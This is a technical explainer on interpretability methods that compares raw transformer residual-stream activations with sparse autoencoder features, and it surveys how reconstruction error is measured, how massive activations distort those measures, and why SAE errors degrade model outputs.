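# Raw residual-stream activations or sparse autoencoder features: how reconstruction error limits interpretability

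## Two ways to read a transformer's internal state

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then outputs a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate vectors are called activations. Interpretability researchers study them to find out what a model represents internally, for example whether a model processing a series of measurements also represents a quantity that doesn't appear in the text.

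Researchers commonly read a transformer's internal state in one of two ways. They either study the raw activations directly or first pass each one through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that rewrites it as a weighted sum of a few learned directions, and then study the weights in that sum. The rewritten version is usually much easier to interpret, but it is an approximation that loses part of the original vector.

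### The residual stream

Each transformer layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Neither of them replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on, so every token position has a running vector that accumulates the output of layer after layer. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the vector after layer ℓ as

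h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

h(ℓ) therefore equals the token's initial vector plus everything that the layers up to ℓ have added. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that mostly folds into the neighbouring weights. From here on, x stands for the raw activation, which is the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position, as the model computed it.

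The idea of a shared stream goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 paper from the AI company Anthropic by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues. The paper describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer "reads" by multiplying the stream by a weight matrix and "writes" by adding a vector to it. Anything one layer passes to a later one has to go through the stream, so it is an obvious place to look for what a model represents.

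The residual stream is also hard to interpret directly. Layers read from it and write to it linearly, so rotating the whole space, and every weight matrix to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The stream therefore has no privileged basis, meaning that its coordinates have no special status compared with any other direction. The hidden neurons inside an MLP do have a privileged basis, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. An MLP layer also typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons as dimensions could already have written to the stream. Elhage and colleagues expected such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret, so they preferred to analyse the connections between layers rather than the stream itself.

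### Features, neurons and superposition

The usual alternative to reading single coordinates is to assume that a feature, a property of the input that the model represents, corresponds to a direction in activation space. The dot product of x with that direction then measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding more of the direction to x should change the model's behaviour accordingly. In the strong form of this assumption, x is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions and nothing else. Barez and colleagues consider the weak form, in which some features work this way, to be well supported, but they list a fair number of counterexamples and conclude that linearity is a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

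Neurons seemed the natural candidates for these directions, at least inside MLPs, but they only occasionally line up with a recognisable property. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), also from Anthropic, describes a neuron in a vision model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and an analyst learns rather little from knowing that one is active.

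The leading explanation is superposition: the network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not orthogonal. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small networks trained on synthetic data, for instance with five features and two dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses a smaller example, three colours in two dimensions. In one version of it, red, green and blue are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so any two have a dot product of −0.5. If only red is present, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative numbers to zero leaves only red. If red and green are both present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the vectors sum to zero, so every readout is zero.

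So the scheme works only as long as few features are present at once. The disturbance between non-orthogonal directions is called interference, and it happens less often when each feature is rarer. Text seems to suit the scheme, since most things a language model might need to represent are absent from any given sentence.

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Only one feature occurs at a time, and each is followed by its own next token. If the neuron turns on for A alone, the model predicts the token after A perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss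 of ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, although nothing here is in superposition. How much superposition a particular set of activations contains is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ from one task to another.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition holds, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and the analyst's job is to recover that list. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) makes this argument and points out that the task is equivalent to sparse dictionary learning, which Olshausen and Field studied in the 1990s. Its method needs only unlabelled activations and far less computing power than training the model did, and the resulting directions scored as more interpretable than those from comparable methods.

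Bricken and colleagues developed much the same method in the same year. They collected 8 billion activations from the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer transformer and trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 learned directions. They also tried more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms, but chose the weaker SAE for two reasons. First, SAEs scale easily to very large datasets. Second, a stronger algorithm might find features that are mathematically recoverable from the activations but that the model can't use. An SAE has about the same architecture as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at separating features.

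The SAE itself is a small network with one hidden layer. Its hidden units are the latents, and there are usually many more of them than x has coordinates. The encoder computes the latents' values z from the activation:

z = σ(W(x − b) + c)

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is an activation function whose job is to leave most latents at zero. Three choices are common:

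- ReLU sets negative values to zero, and an L1 penalty during training (a charge proportional to the sum of the latents' values) pushes many of the rest down to zero as well.
- TopK keeps the k largest values and sets all others to zero.
- JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold, which training sets separately for each latent.

The decoder then builds an approximation of x, written x̂, by adding up the decoder directions d, each multiplied by its latent's value:

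x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of several language models. The smallest model's residual stream has 512 dimensions, while its SAE, in their default setting, has 32,768 latents, of which at most 32 are active on any one vector.

In the ReLU version, training minimises the loss

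‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The left-hand term rewards a close reconstruction and the right-hand term rewards sparsity. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) describes how the coefficient λ controls the trade-off between them. Raising λ leaves fewer latents active and makes them easier to interpret, but worsens the reconstruction. With no penalty at all, the SAE could simply memorise its data without disentangling anything. The decoder directions must also have length 1. Otherwise training could shrink all the latents' values and lengthen the directions to compensate, which would lower the penalty and change nothing else.

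What the reconstruction misses is the reconstruction error, written e:

x = x̂ + e

This identity is exact because e is defined as whatever remains. The loss keeps e short on average but does not depend on its direction. Bricken and colleagues note that training in their method does not use the learned directions' effect on the model's output. The loss therefore treats an error that has no effect on later layers the same as an equally long error that changes the prediction.

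### A two-dimensional example

Let x = (1.0, 0.9), and let the SAE have three latents with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. All offsets are zero. The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, and a TopK function with k = 1 keeps only the latent with the largest result active.

The dot products are 1.0 for the horizontal direction, 0.9 for the vertical one, and 1.9/√2 ≈ 1.34 for the diagonal. The diagonal latent is selected because its dot product is the largest, and the decoder returns 1.34 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0.95, 0.95). The error e = (0.05, −0.05) has a squared length of 0.005, against 1.81 for x, so the SAE has lost 0.28% of the squared length. The horizontal latent alone would have lost 45%.

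By that measure the reconstruction is excellent. But x also carried the information that its first coordinate is larger than its second, by 0.1, and in x̂ the two are equal. If some later layer happens to read the difference between the coordinates, it gets 0.1 from the raw activation and exactly 0 from the reconstruction. The whole of that quantity went into the 0.28%. (With two latents allowed, the horizontal and vertical directions would rebuild x perfectly, so it is the demand for sparsity that causes the loss here.)

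An L1 penalty adds reconstruction error of its own. With only the diagonal latent, the ReLU loss and λ = 0.1, the latent value that minimises the loss falls from 1.34 to 1.34 − λ/2, about 1.29, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the slightly worse reconstruction. The reconstruction drops to about (0.915, 0.915) and the lost share rises to 0.41%. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, call this systematic underestimate shrinkage. They split the encoder into one part that selects the active latents and another that estimates their values, and applied the penalty only to the first. TopK avoids shrinkage more simply because it has no L1 penalty, but neither method brings e to zero.

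### What each approach gives the analyst

Raw activations are the exact vectors that later layers take as input, so no information has been lost to approximation. But the activation space contains infinitely many directions, and in the residual stream there is no reason to prefer the coordinate axes, so the analyst needs some way to choose which directions to study. The usual choice is a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a property from the activations. Training a probe requires examples labelled with that property, so probes can find only properties that someone has thought to look for. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

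An SAE supplies candidate directions without labels. The analyst can examine the texts that most activate each latent and may find a feature that nobody had in mind. Barez and colleagues see SAEs as designed for this kind of open-ended discovery, and consider probes the more direct tool once the property of interest is known. However, every statement about the latents describes only the reconstruction x̂, so the analysis misses whatever is in the error e, which the model still uses.

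The choice between raw activations and sparse autoencoder features depends on whether the learned directions are more useful to an investigation than the part of the activation they leave out. A small reconstruction error may hardly matter for a rough account of what a passage is about. The choice is less obvious when the output is a number and the third digit matters. Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*. They worked mainly with the raw activations of a language model that forecasts the positions of masses on springs.

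## How reconstruction quality is measured and what the scores hide

An analyst who studies a model through an SAE needs to know how much of the activation is missing. Researchers measure this by comparing the reconstruction x̂ directly with the original activation x, or by splicing, which means replacing x with x̂ partway through the model's computation, running the later layers on x̂, and checking how much worse the output gets. The two methods can give very different results, and the scores that papers quote most often tend to make an SAE look better than it is.

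### Fraction of variance unexplained

The squared length of the error e says little by itself, because activations are much longer in some models than in others. The usual remedy is to divide by the variance of the activations, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation, and both means are taken over a large sample of tokens. A perfect SAE has an FVU of 0, and an SAE that always returned x̄ would have an FVU of 1. Many papers instead report "variance explained", which is 1 − FVU.

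FVU takes little compute because the later layers don't have to run, but like the SAE's training loss, it doesn't measure how the error affects those layers. It also weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, so if one direction has far more variance than the rest, the score mostly reflects how well the SAE reconstructs that direction.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI's paper on SAEs for GPT-2 and GPT-4, points out that squared error is not a fair way to compare SAEs with different numbers of latents, because a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to reach. A higher L0, the average number of latents active per token, also makes a low error easier to reach. In the extreme case, an "SAE" whose latents are the coordinates of x has no error and explains nothing. Some real SAEs come fairly close to this. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin,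 Townsend and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a public SAE for Pythia-160m, a small open model, that uses an average of 640 active latents per token to reconstruct activations with only 768 coordinates.

### Splice cost and KL divergence

Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Language models are trained to minimise it, and its unit is the nat. One measure of reconstruction quality is how much the cross-entropy increases when the reconstruction x̂ replaces the original activation x in the model. An increase of 0.1 nats means that the geometric mean of p has fallen by about 10%.

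The increase in loss after splicing in the reconstruction reflects how later layers process the error, but it depends only on the probability of the correct token. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong tokens 0.4 and 0.1. If splicing only swaps the probabilities of the two wrong tokens, the loss doesn't increase, even though a different wrong token is now more likely.

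The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence detects this because it compares the whole distribution. It is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all tokens, where p is the original probability and q is the spliced one. In the example, this is 0.4 ln 4 + 0.1 ln ¼, or about 0.42 nats. KL divergence is never negative, so an improvement at one position can't offset damage at another, as it can in the splice cost. I think most interpretability researchers would agree that it also suits the purpose better, since the aim is to explain the model as it is, including its mistakes.

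 A mean over tokens can still hide a small group of tokens on which splicing does most of its harm.

Neither number means the same thing in every model. Many tokens are easy to predict, and a strong model may get them right even when most of its internal computation is disrupted. The same KL divergence could therefore reflect more internal damage in a large model than in a small one.

### Loss recovered

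To put the splice cost on a fixed scale, many papers compare it with the damage from deleting the activation altogether, which usually means setting it to zero:

loss recovered = (deleted loss − spliced loss) / (deleted loss − original loss)

Suppose a model's loss is 2 nats originally, 3 with the SAE's reconstruction spliced in, and 13 with the activations deleted. The SAE recovers 10/11 of the loss, or about 91%. But a loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing at random among about 7 tokens, and a loss of 3 to choosing among about 20, so splicing in the reconstruction makes the model far worse at predicting the next token.

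The score is high because deleting the whole residual stream halfway through a model destroys its predictions, which makes the denominator very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, guessing uniformly gives a loss of only ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats, so the model in this example does worse after deletion than uniform guessing. With uniform guessing as the baseline, the same SAE would score about 89%. If deletion had raised the loss to 23, the SAE would score 95%, even though its effect on the model's predictions would be exactly the same.

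The figures that Yin and colleagues give for public SAEs show the same compression:

| Model and SAE type | L0 | Splice cost (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, ReLU | 122 | 0.404 | 94.5% |
| GPT-2 small, ReLU | 51 | 0.142 | 98.6% |
| GPT-2 small, TopK | 32 | 0.114 | 98.9% |
| Pythia-160m, TopK | 160 | 0.125 | 98.3% |
| Pythia-160m, TopK | 640 | 0.010 | 99.9% |

In GPT-2 small, one percentage point of loss recovered corresponds to about 0.1 nats of loss. Improvements also look very small on this scale. Yin and colleagues replaced the fixed activation function of the GPT-2 ReLU SAE with a trainable one and retrained it at about the same L0. The loss added by splicing in the SAE's reconstruction fell by 29%, but loss recovered rose only from 98.6% to 99.0%. Squared error fell by just 3%, so a reader who saw only the squared error would have missed most of the improvement.

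### Loss as equivalent training compute

Researchers can also make the increase in loss from splicing in reconstructions more meaningful by estimating how much compute it would take to train a model as good as the spliced one. Loss falls slowly and fairly predictably as training compute grows, so a small increase in loss can correspond to a large reduction in compute.

As an illustration, let the loss be proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute. Doubling the compute then lowers the loss by about 3.4%. If splicing raises a weak model's loss from 4.5 to 5.0, the result matches a model trained with about 12% of the original compute. If it raises a stronger model's loss from 1.5 to 2.0, the result matches one trained with about 0.3%, although the splice cost is 0.5 nats in both cases. The model above whose loss rose from 2 to 3 would be down to about 0.03%, with 91% of its loss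 recovered. (Real scaling curves have other exponents and usually a floor below which the loss can't fall, so these numbers only show the direction of the effect.)

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* reported a score of about 0.1 on this scale for an SAE with 16 million latents. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. This result is from 2024 and covers one SAE at one layer, so it doesn't show how well current SAEs perform.

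The conversion requires a scaling curve for models of the same family, with the same tokeniser and on the same text, which is often unavailable. GPT-2 small, for example, is the smallest model in its family, so there is no weaker GPT-2 to compare it with. The score is also a single number, so it doesn't show which abilities the model has lost.

Researchers disagree about how much a poor score on this scale matters. Some argue that only a complete account of a model has to match its loss on all text, and that an SAE can fall short of this and still be useful for monitoring or for explaining one narrow task. Others reply that almost any decomposition reconstructs activations well on a narrow enough set of inputs. If the set contained only one activation, repeated, a single latent pointing along it could reconstruct it perfectly. Good reconstruction on a narrow set is therefore weak evidence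 that the latents match the variables the model computes with, and explanations built on them may fail on new inputs. Both points seem right, and together they imply that researchers shouldn't claim an explanation covers more kinds of text than the fidelity test did.

### Task accuracy after splicing

Benchmark accuracy is a more concrete measure of the damage. In an early test from 2024, *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, Anders and Bloom replaced GPT-2 small's residual-stream activations with SAE reconstructions, one layer at a time. They used 1,000 passages from Lambada, a benchmark in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. The unmodified model got 26.6% right. Accuracy hardly changed with reconstructions at early layers but fell appreciably with reconstructions at late layers.

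The layers ranked somewhat differently by cross-entropy on the same passages. Layers 10 and 11 had about the same loss after splicing, but layer 11 gave fewer correct answers. Anders and Bloom also sorted the passages by whether the original model, the spliced model, both or neither had answered correctly. The four groups had roughly the same distributions of squared error and of change in cross-entropy, so neither measure helped much in predicting which answers would change. In some cases the spliced model answered correctly even though the correct word's probability had fallen, because the probability of the original model's top word had fallen further.

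Accuracy can also miss damage caused by reconstruction error. If the probability of the right answer drops from 0.9 to 0.4 but it remains the top choice, accuracy doesn't change. If a model already fails on 73% of the passages, reconstruction error can't lower its score on those. For a model that outputs a number, an answer is rarely just right or wrong, so the test has to measure how far off the answer is.

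Anders and Bloom found a larger problem when they ran SAEs trained on 128-token passages on passages of 1,024 tokens. The squared error and the loss added by splicing in reconstructions were reasonable up to about position 128, then rose steeply, most of all in the early layers. A good average over short passages would have hidden this rise. Splicing at an early layer also usually increased the reconstruction error of the SAEs at later layers, so an analysis that uses SAEs at several layers should be tested with all of them in place.

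The averages exclude the first token of each text because its activation has a much larger norm than the others. Excluding it has a very large effect on the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

### How one direction can dominate FVU

Many transformers produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first. These positions act as attention sinks, where attention heads in later layers put much of their weight largely regardless of the text. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied the consequences for SAEs in ten language models. For each model, they trained several TopK SAEs on the residual stream at a middle layer, varying only the random seed. Each SAE had four times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, with 64 latents active at once.

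Massive activations stretch the data along one direction, the first principal component (PC1), which is the direction along which the activations vary most. In the ten models PC1 accounts for between about 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Let w₁ be this share. The error splits into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up, so

FVU = w₁ × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w₁) × (FVU outside PC1)

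The SAEs rebuild PC1 almost exactly, and errors along it make up less than 0.3% of the total. Dropping the PC1 term leaves

FVU outside PC1 ≈ FVU / (1 − w₁)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, w₁ is 99.888%, so the factor 1/(1 − w₁) is about 890. The SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance, but they miss 33% of the variance outside PC1. The approximation held to within 0.2% in the nine models for which Delisle and Tan measured it:

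| Model | PC1's share of variance | FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Splice cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 0.108 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 0.159 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 0.176 |
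| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

The SAEs for Gemma-2-9B have the highest ordinary FVU of the nine, yet splicing their reconstructions into the model degrades its predictions the least. FVU outside PC1 is a better measure of what an SAE has missed, but it doesn't predict the degradation across models either. Qwen has the highest FVU outside PC1 but only middling degradation.

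An SAE's reconstruction score should arguably count PC1, since PC1 is part of the activation and the models need it. Replacing the PC1 component with its overall average raised Qwen's cross-entropy from 2.58 to 8.44. But in several models the component carries little information about the text, and nearly all of what the model represents about its input lies outside it. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the component with its average at the same token position left the loss almost unchanged. Delisle and Tan also trained linear probes on four text-classification tasks, and removing PC1 from the raw activations changed the average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model tested.

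These SAEs were small and trained on only five million tokens, so the 33% figure may not apply to the best available ones. But the public SAEs that Delisle and Tan evaluated also have substantial reconstruction error. Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, leaves 32% to 44% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, with around 30 to 35 latents active.

### Why the most important latents did not reappear

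Massive activations also distort rankings of the latents. Researchers often rank latents by importance, measured as the rise in cross-entropy when they set one latent to zero in the reconstruction, and then study the top of the list. Delisle and Tan found that the top latents were less reproducible than randomly chosen ones, although one would expect the model and the data to constrain the most important latents most tightly. They counted a latent as reproduced if an SAE with another seed had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In five of the ten models, an average of between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 latents had no counterpart, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents.

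The cause is that a TopK SAE can rebuild PC1 in infinitely many ways. Let v be the PC1 direction and a the amount of it in x. One latent pointing along v with the value a does the job. So do two latents tilted 60 degrees away from v on opposite sides, each with the value a:

a(0.5v + 0.87u) + a(0.5v − 0.87u) = av

The sideways direction u can be any direction perpendicular to v, because its two contributions cancel. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how large their values are, so all these solutions satisfy it equally well, and each training run ends up with a different one. Delisle and Tan call the tilted latents "tiles". Each SAE has between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of its active dictionary.

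Setting one tile to zero removes half of the PC1 component and leaves 0.87a of the sideways direction uncancelled. Because a is enormous on the affected tokens, the later layers receive a large vector that never occurs in normal operation, and the loss rises sharply. Most of this damage comes from the broken cancellation, so the rise in loss makes the tile look more important than it is. To check this, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top-50 latent's contribution and left PC1 intact. This reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models.

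Although an L1 penalty causes shrinkage, it also removes the ambiguity because it penalizes large values. The two tilted latents have a combined value of 2a, while the single aligned latent has a value of a. Adding such a penalty to the TopK SAEs for GPT-2 raised the share of reproduced top-50 latents from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed L0 and the error outside PC1 by less than 1%. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty reached 95% to 100% in every model tested.

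### The correction and its gains

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract the PC1 component from each activation, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back to the reconstruction before passing it to the model. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents reproduced rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

Reconstruction also improved, though mostly in one model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the error outside PC1 fell by 33.9% and the splice cost by 43.8%. In the other eight models, the error fell by 0.8% to 4.9% and the splice cost by 0.6% to 10.6%. This is probably because PC1 had been using up more latents in Qwen. On ordinary tokens, about 27 of the 64 active latents were partly aligned with PC1 in Qwen, compared with only 1 to 3 in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, the other two models Delisle and Tan checked. On tokens with massive activations, the number was about 63 in all three. The corrected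 SAE does have one extra number, the PC1 component itself. When Delisle and Tan compensated by cutting it to 63 active latents, Qwen kept 99.4% of its gain and three other models kept 68% to 80%.

For most of the models, the correction improves the ranking much more than it improves the reconstruction. Even with PC1 excluded, the SAEs fail to capture 11% to 28% of the remaining variance.

Researchers with an existing SAE can get most of the benefit for the ranking without retraining by leaving out every latent whose decoder direction has a squared cosine of 0.01 or more with PC1. This excludes at most 4% of the active dictionary. Of the top 50 latents that remain, 77.5% to 96% reappear in other runs. Delisle and Tan tried to make GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen switch between "is" and "are" by changing five latents from the top 50. This never worked with the original rankings, but after the exclusion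 it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively. The success rates were still low, but the selected latents were now related to the task.

### Where the effect is weak

The two Gemma models have the lowest PC1 shares, and their rankings were reliable without correction, with 87% and 92% of the top 50 latents reappearing. Their FVU still understates the error outside PC1 by factors of 4.5 and 3.3. Layer depth also matters. At the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top latents reappeared without correction.

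Leaving out the first token almost removes the problem in some models, reducing PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and to 4% in GPT-2. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%, because massive activations also occur later in the text. The composition of the test set can therefore change the score a lot. Delisle and Tan evaluated one public SAE for Pythia-160M on chunks of 128 tokens and on contexts of 2,049 tokens, where first tokens are much rarer. The usual score, FVU, was much worse on the longer contexts (11.9% versus 2.4%), although FVU outside PC1 was slightly better (17.8% versus 19.4%).

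Preprocessing has a similar effect. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs rescale each activation before encoding it. For one of them, the error outside PC1 is 1.03 times the reported FVU when both are measured on the rescaled activations, and 10.9 times when both are measured on the original ones. This ratio is between 1.0 and about 2.2 for most of the public SAEs that Delisle and Tan tested on models from Google and Meta. Qwen Scope, a collection of SAEs for Alibaba's models, is an exception. Its developers excluded activations with extremely large norms from training. One of its SAEs has an FVU of 0.24 when the test set leaves out those tokens, but an FVU above 1, worse than always returning the average activation, when it includes them.

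Splicing in a reconstruction can raise cross-entropy only slightly even when its FVU is high. Delisle and Tan also tried whitening, which rescales the activations before training so that all directions have similar variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B this made the total FVU 2.4 times as large, but the error outside PC1 fell by 39% and the spliced model's cross-entropy fell from 2.50 to 2.46.

### What a paper should report

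A reader can judge an SAE's fidelity only if the paper gives enough detail to undo these distortions. At a minimum, that means:

- The layer, the dimension of the activations, the number of latents and L0, since a low error is easy to get with many active latents.
- FVU in total and outside PC1, with PC1's share of the variance. The paper should state which tokens the average includes and whether it refers to the original or the rescaled activations.
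- The original, spliced and deleted losses as three separate numbers. From these the reader can calculate the splice cost and loss recovered, or substitute a different baseline. The losses of smaller models from the same family, on the same text, would also allow a conversion into training compute.
- The KL divergence, with its highest percentiles as well as its mean.
- Results on the task the paper is about, before and after splicing, on texts as long as the ones it analyses. If the analysis uses SAEs at several layers, the test should splice all of them at once.
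- For any claim about a particular latent, whether it reappears in an SAE trained with a different seed.

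## What the reconstruction error contains and why it changes the output

FVU measures only the length of the reconstruction error e, but later layers respond much more strongly to errors in some directions than in others. For small errors, we can use a short formula to calculate how much the output degrades.

### How the output depends on the direction of the error

Before a transformer outputs probabilities, it gives each token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Let J be the matrix that lists how much each logit changes per unit change in each coordinate of x. Splicing moves the activation from x to x − e, so a small error changes the logits by about −Je. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives what such a change does to the probabilities. With e as the change, the KL divergence between the original output and the spliced one is

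KL ≈ ½ eᵀFe, where F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

Here p is the list of original next-token probabilities, and diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of those probabilities. The right-hand side is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its original probability. If the error raises every logit by the same amount, the variance is zero and the prediction stays the same. A moderate change to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million has almost no effect.

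The KL divergence is zero when e is zero and can't be negative, so its slope there is zero and the formula has no term proportional to e. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows that the curvature of the later layers drops out for the same reason, which makes F exact for vanishingly small errors even though J contains only first-order slopes. Doubling the length of a small error therefore roughly quadruples the KL divergence, and reversing the error's direction leaves the divergence about the same.

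The two-dimensional example from earlier had x = (1.0, 0.9) and e = (0.05, −0.05). Suppose the later layers compute logits for two tokens, and the gap between the logits is ten times the difference between the activation's two coordinates. The raw activation gives a gap of 1 and probabilities of 73% and 27%. The reconstruction gives a gap of 0 and probabilities of 50% each. The formula predicts a KL divergence of 0.098 nats, and the exact value is 0.111. An equally long error of (0.05, 0.05) would leave the difference between the coordinates unchanged, so the probabilities would not change.

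Direction matters even more in a real model because the residual stream has so many dimensions. The one in GPT-2 small has 768. If the output depended equally on 10 of them and not on the rest, a random error would have, on average, 1.3% of its squared length in those 10. An error of the same length entirely within them would cause about 77 times as much KL divergence.

*FishBack* (2026) uses the same formula to study changes to the residual stream and points out that it holds only while the second-order term dominates. SAE errors can easily be too large for the formula to hold. F also has to be recalculated for every token because J and p depend on the text. In addition, an error at one position can affect predictions at later positions through attention. The formula explains why the error's direction matters, but it can't replace splicing in the reconstruction and measuring the result.

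*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) tested how far the directions with the most variance differ from those with the most influence. It compressed a language model's internal state to a tight budget, keeping the dictionary and solver the same and varying only the measure of error used in training. The intact model had a perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) of 29.3. Training for plain reconstruction gave a perplexity of 362. Weighting errors by the model's sensitivity, as F does, gave 184, which is about 0.68 nats lower in cross-entropy.

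The weights have to match the model's sensitivities, though. Weighting all logit directions equally produced a perplexity of 512, because it inflated hundreds of directions that hardly affect the output. The sensitivity-weighted target gave 184, which is still far above 29.3. A different compression network trained on the same target reached 78, so the measure of error was only part of the problem.

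### Why errors in the residual stream cost more

Researchers also train SAEs on the output of a single attention module or MLP, before the model adds it to the residual stream. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a collection of SAEs for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer of Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The FVU was roughly the same in all three places, but replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction consistently raised the model's loss more than replacing an attention or MLP output.

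Their conjectured explanation is that an error in the residual stream affects everything the earlier layers have passed on, whereas one module's output is usually a small part of the total. If an MLP's output has a tenth of the stream's variance and both SAEs have an FVU of 20%, the error in the MLP's output equals 2% of the stream's variance, while the error in the stream equals 20%. If the later layers are equally sensitive to both errors, the formula gives a KL divergence ten times as large for the residual-stream SAE.

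An FVU that is acceptable for an MLP may be too high for the residual stream. This difference is partly obscured in loss recovered, which is measured relative to deleting the activations, because deleting the whole stream does far more damage than deleting one module's output.

### The comparison with random errors

If the direction of e were unrelated to what the model computes, an SAE's error would change the model's output about as much as a random error of the same length. In March 2024, an interpretability researcher tested this on GPT-2 small, with 2 million tokens of text in sequences of 128. The SAEs had 32 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. For each activation x, the researcher compared the SAE's reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from x.

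In the residual stream, the SAE errors caused 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL divergence of the random errors, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. The post that reported the experiment called the SAE errors "pathological", and the term has remained in use.

The overall shrinkage of the reconstructions couldn't explain the gap. These SAEs used an L1 penalty and their reconstructions were too short, but shortening x to the length of its reconstruction, without changing its direction, caused almost no KL divergence. Lengthening the reconstruction to match x made the damage slightly worse. These tests don't rule out that shrinkage of individual latents changes the direction of their sum.

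A second possible explanation was that SAE errors at neighbouring tokens are correlated and add up, while random errors partly cancel. To test this, the researcher replaced the activation at a single token. The total damage was smaller, but the SAE error still caused more than twice as much KL divergence at that token as a random error did. The whole distribution had shifted, so a few outliers didn't explain the higher average. Compared with 500 random errors of the same length, the SAE errors at some tokens were about average, while those at others were far worse than nearly all the random errors. The gap was no larger for rare tokens than for common ones.

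Researchers who discussed the result offered several explanations:

- The baseline was too gentle. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random error mostly falls in directions that the model hardly uses.
- The SAE omitted whole features. In GPT-2 small, the vectors that encode token position span about 20 dimensions, so reconstructing the position alone might need about 20 active latents. A penalty on active latents discourages this.
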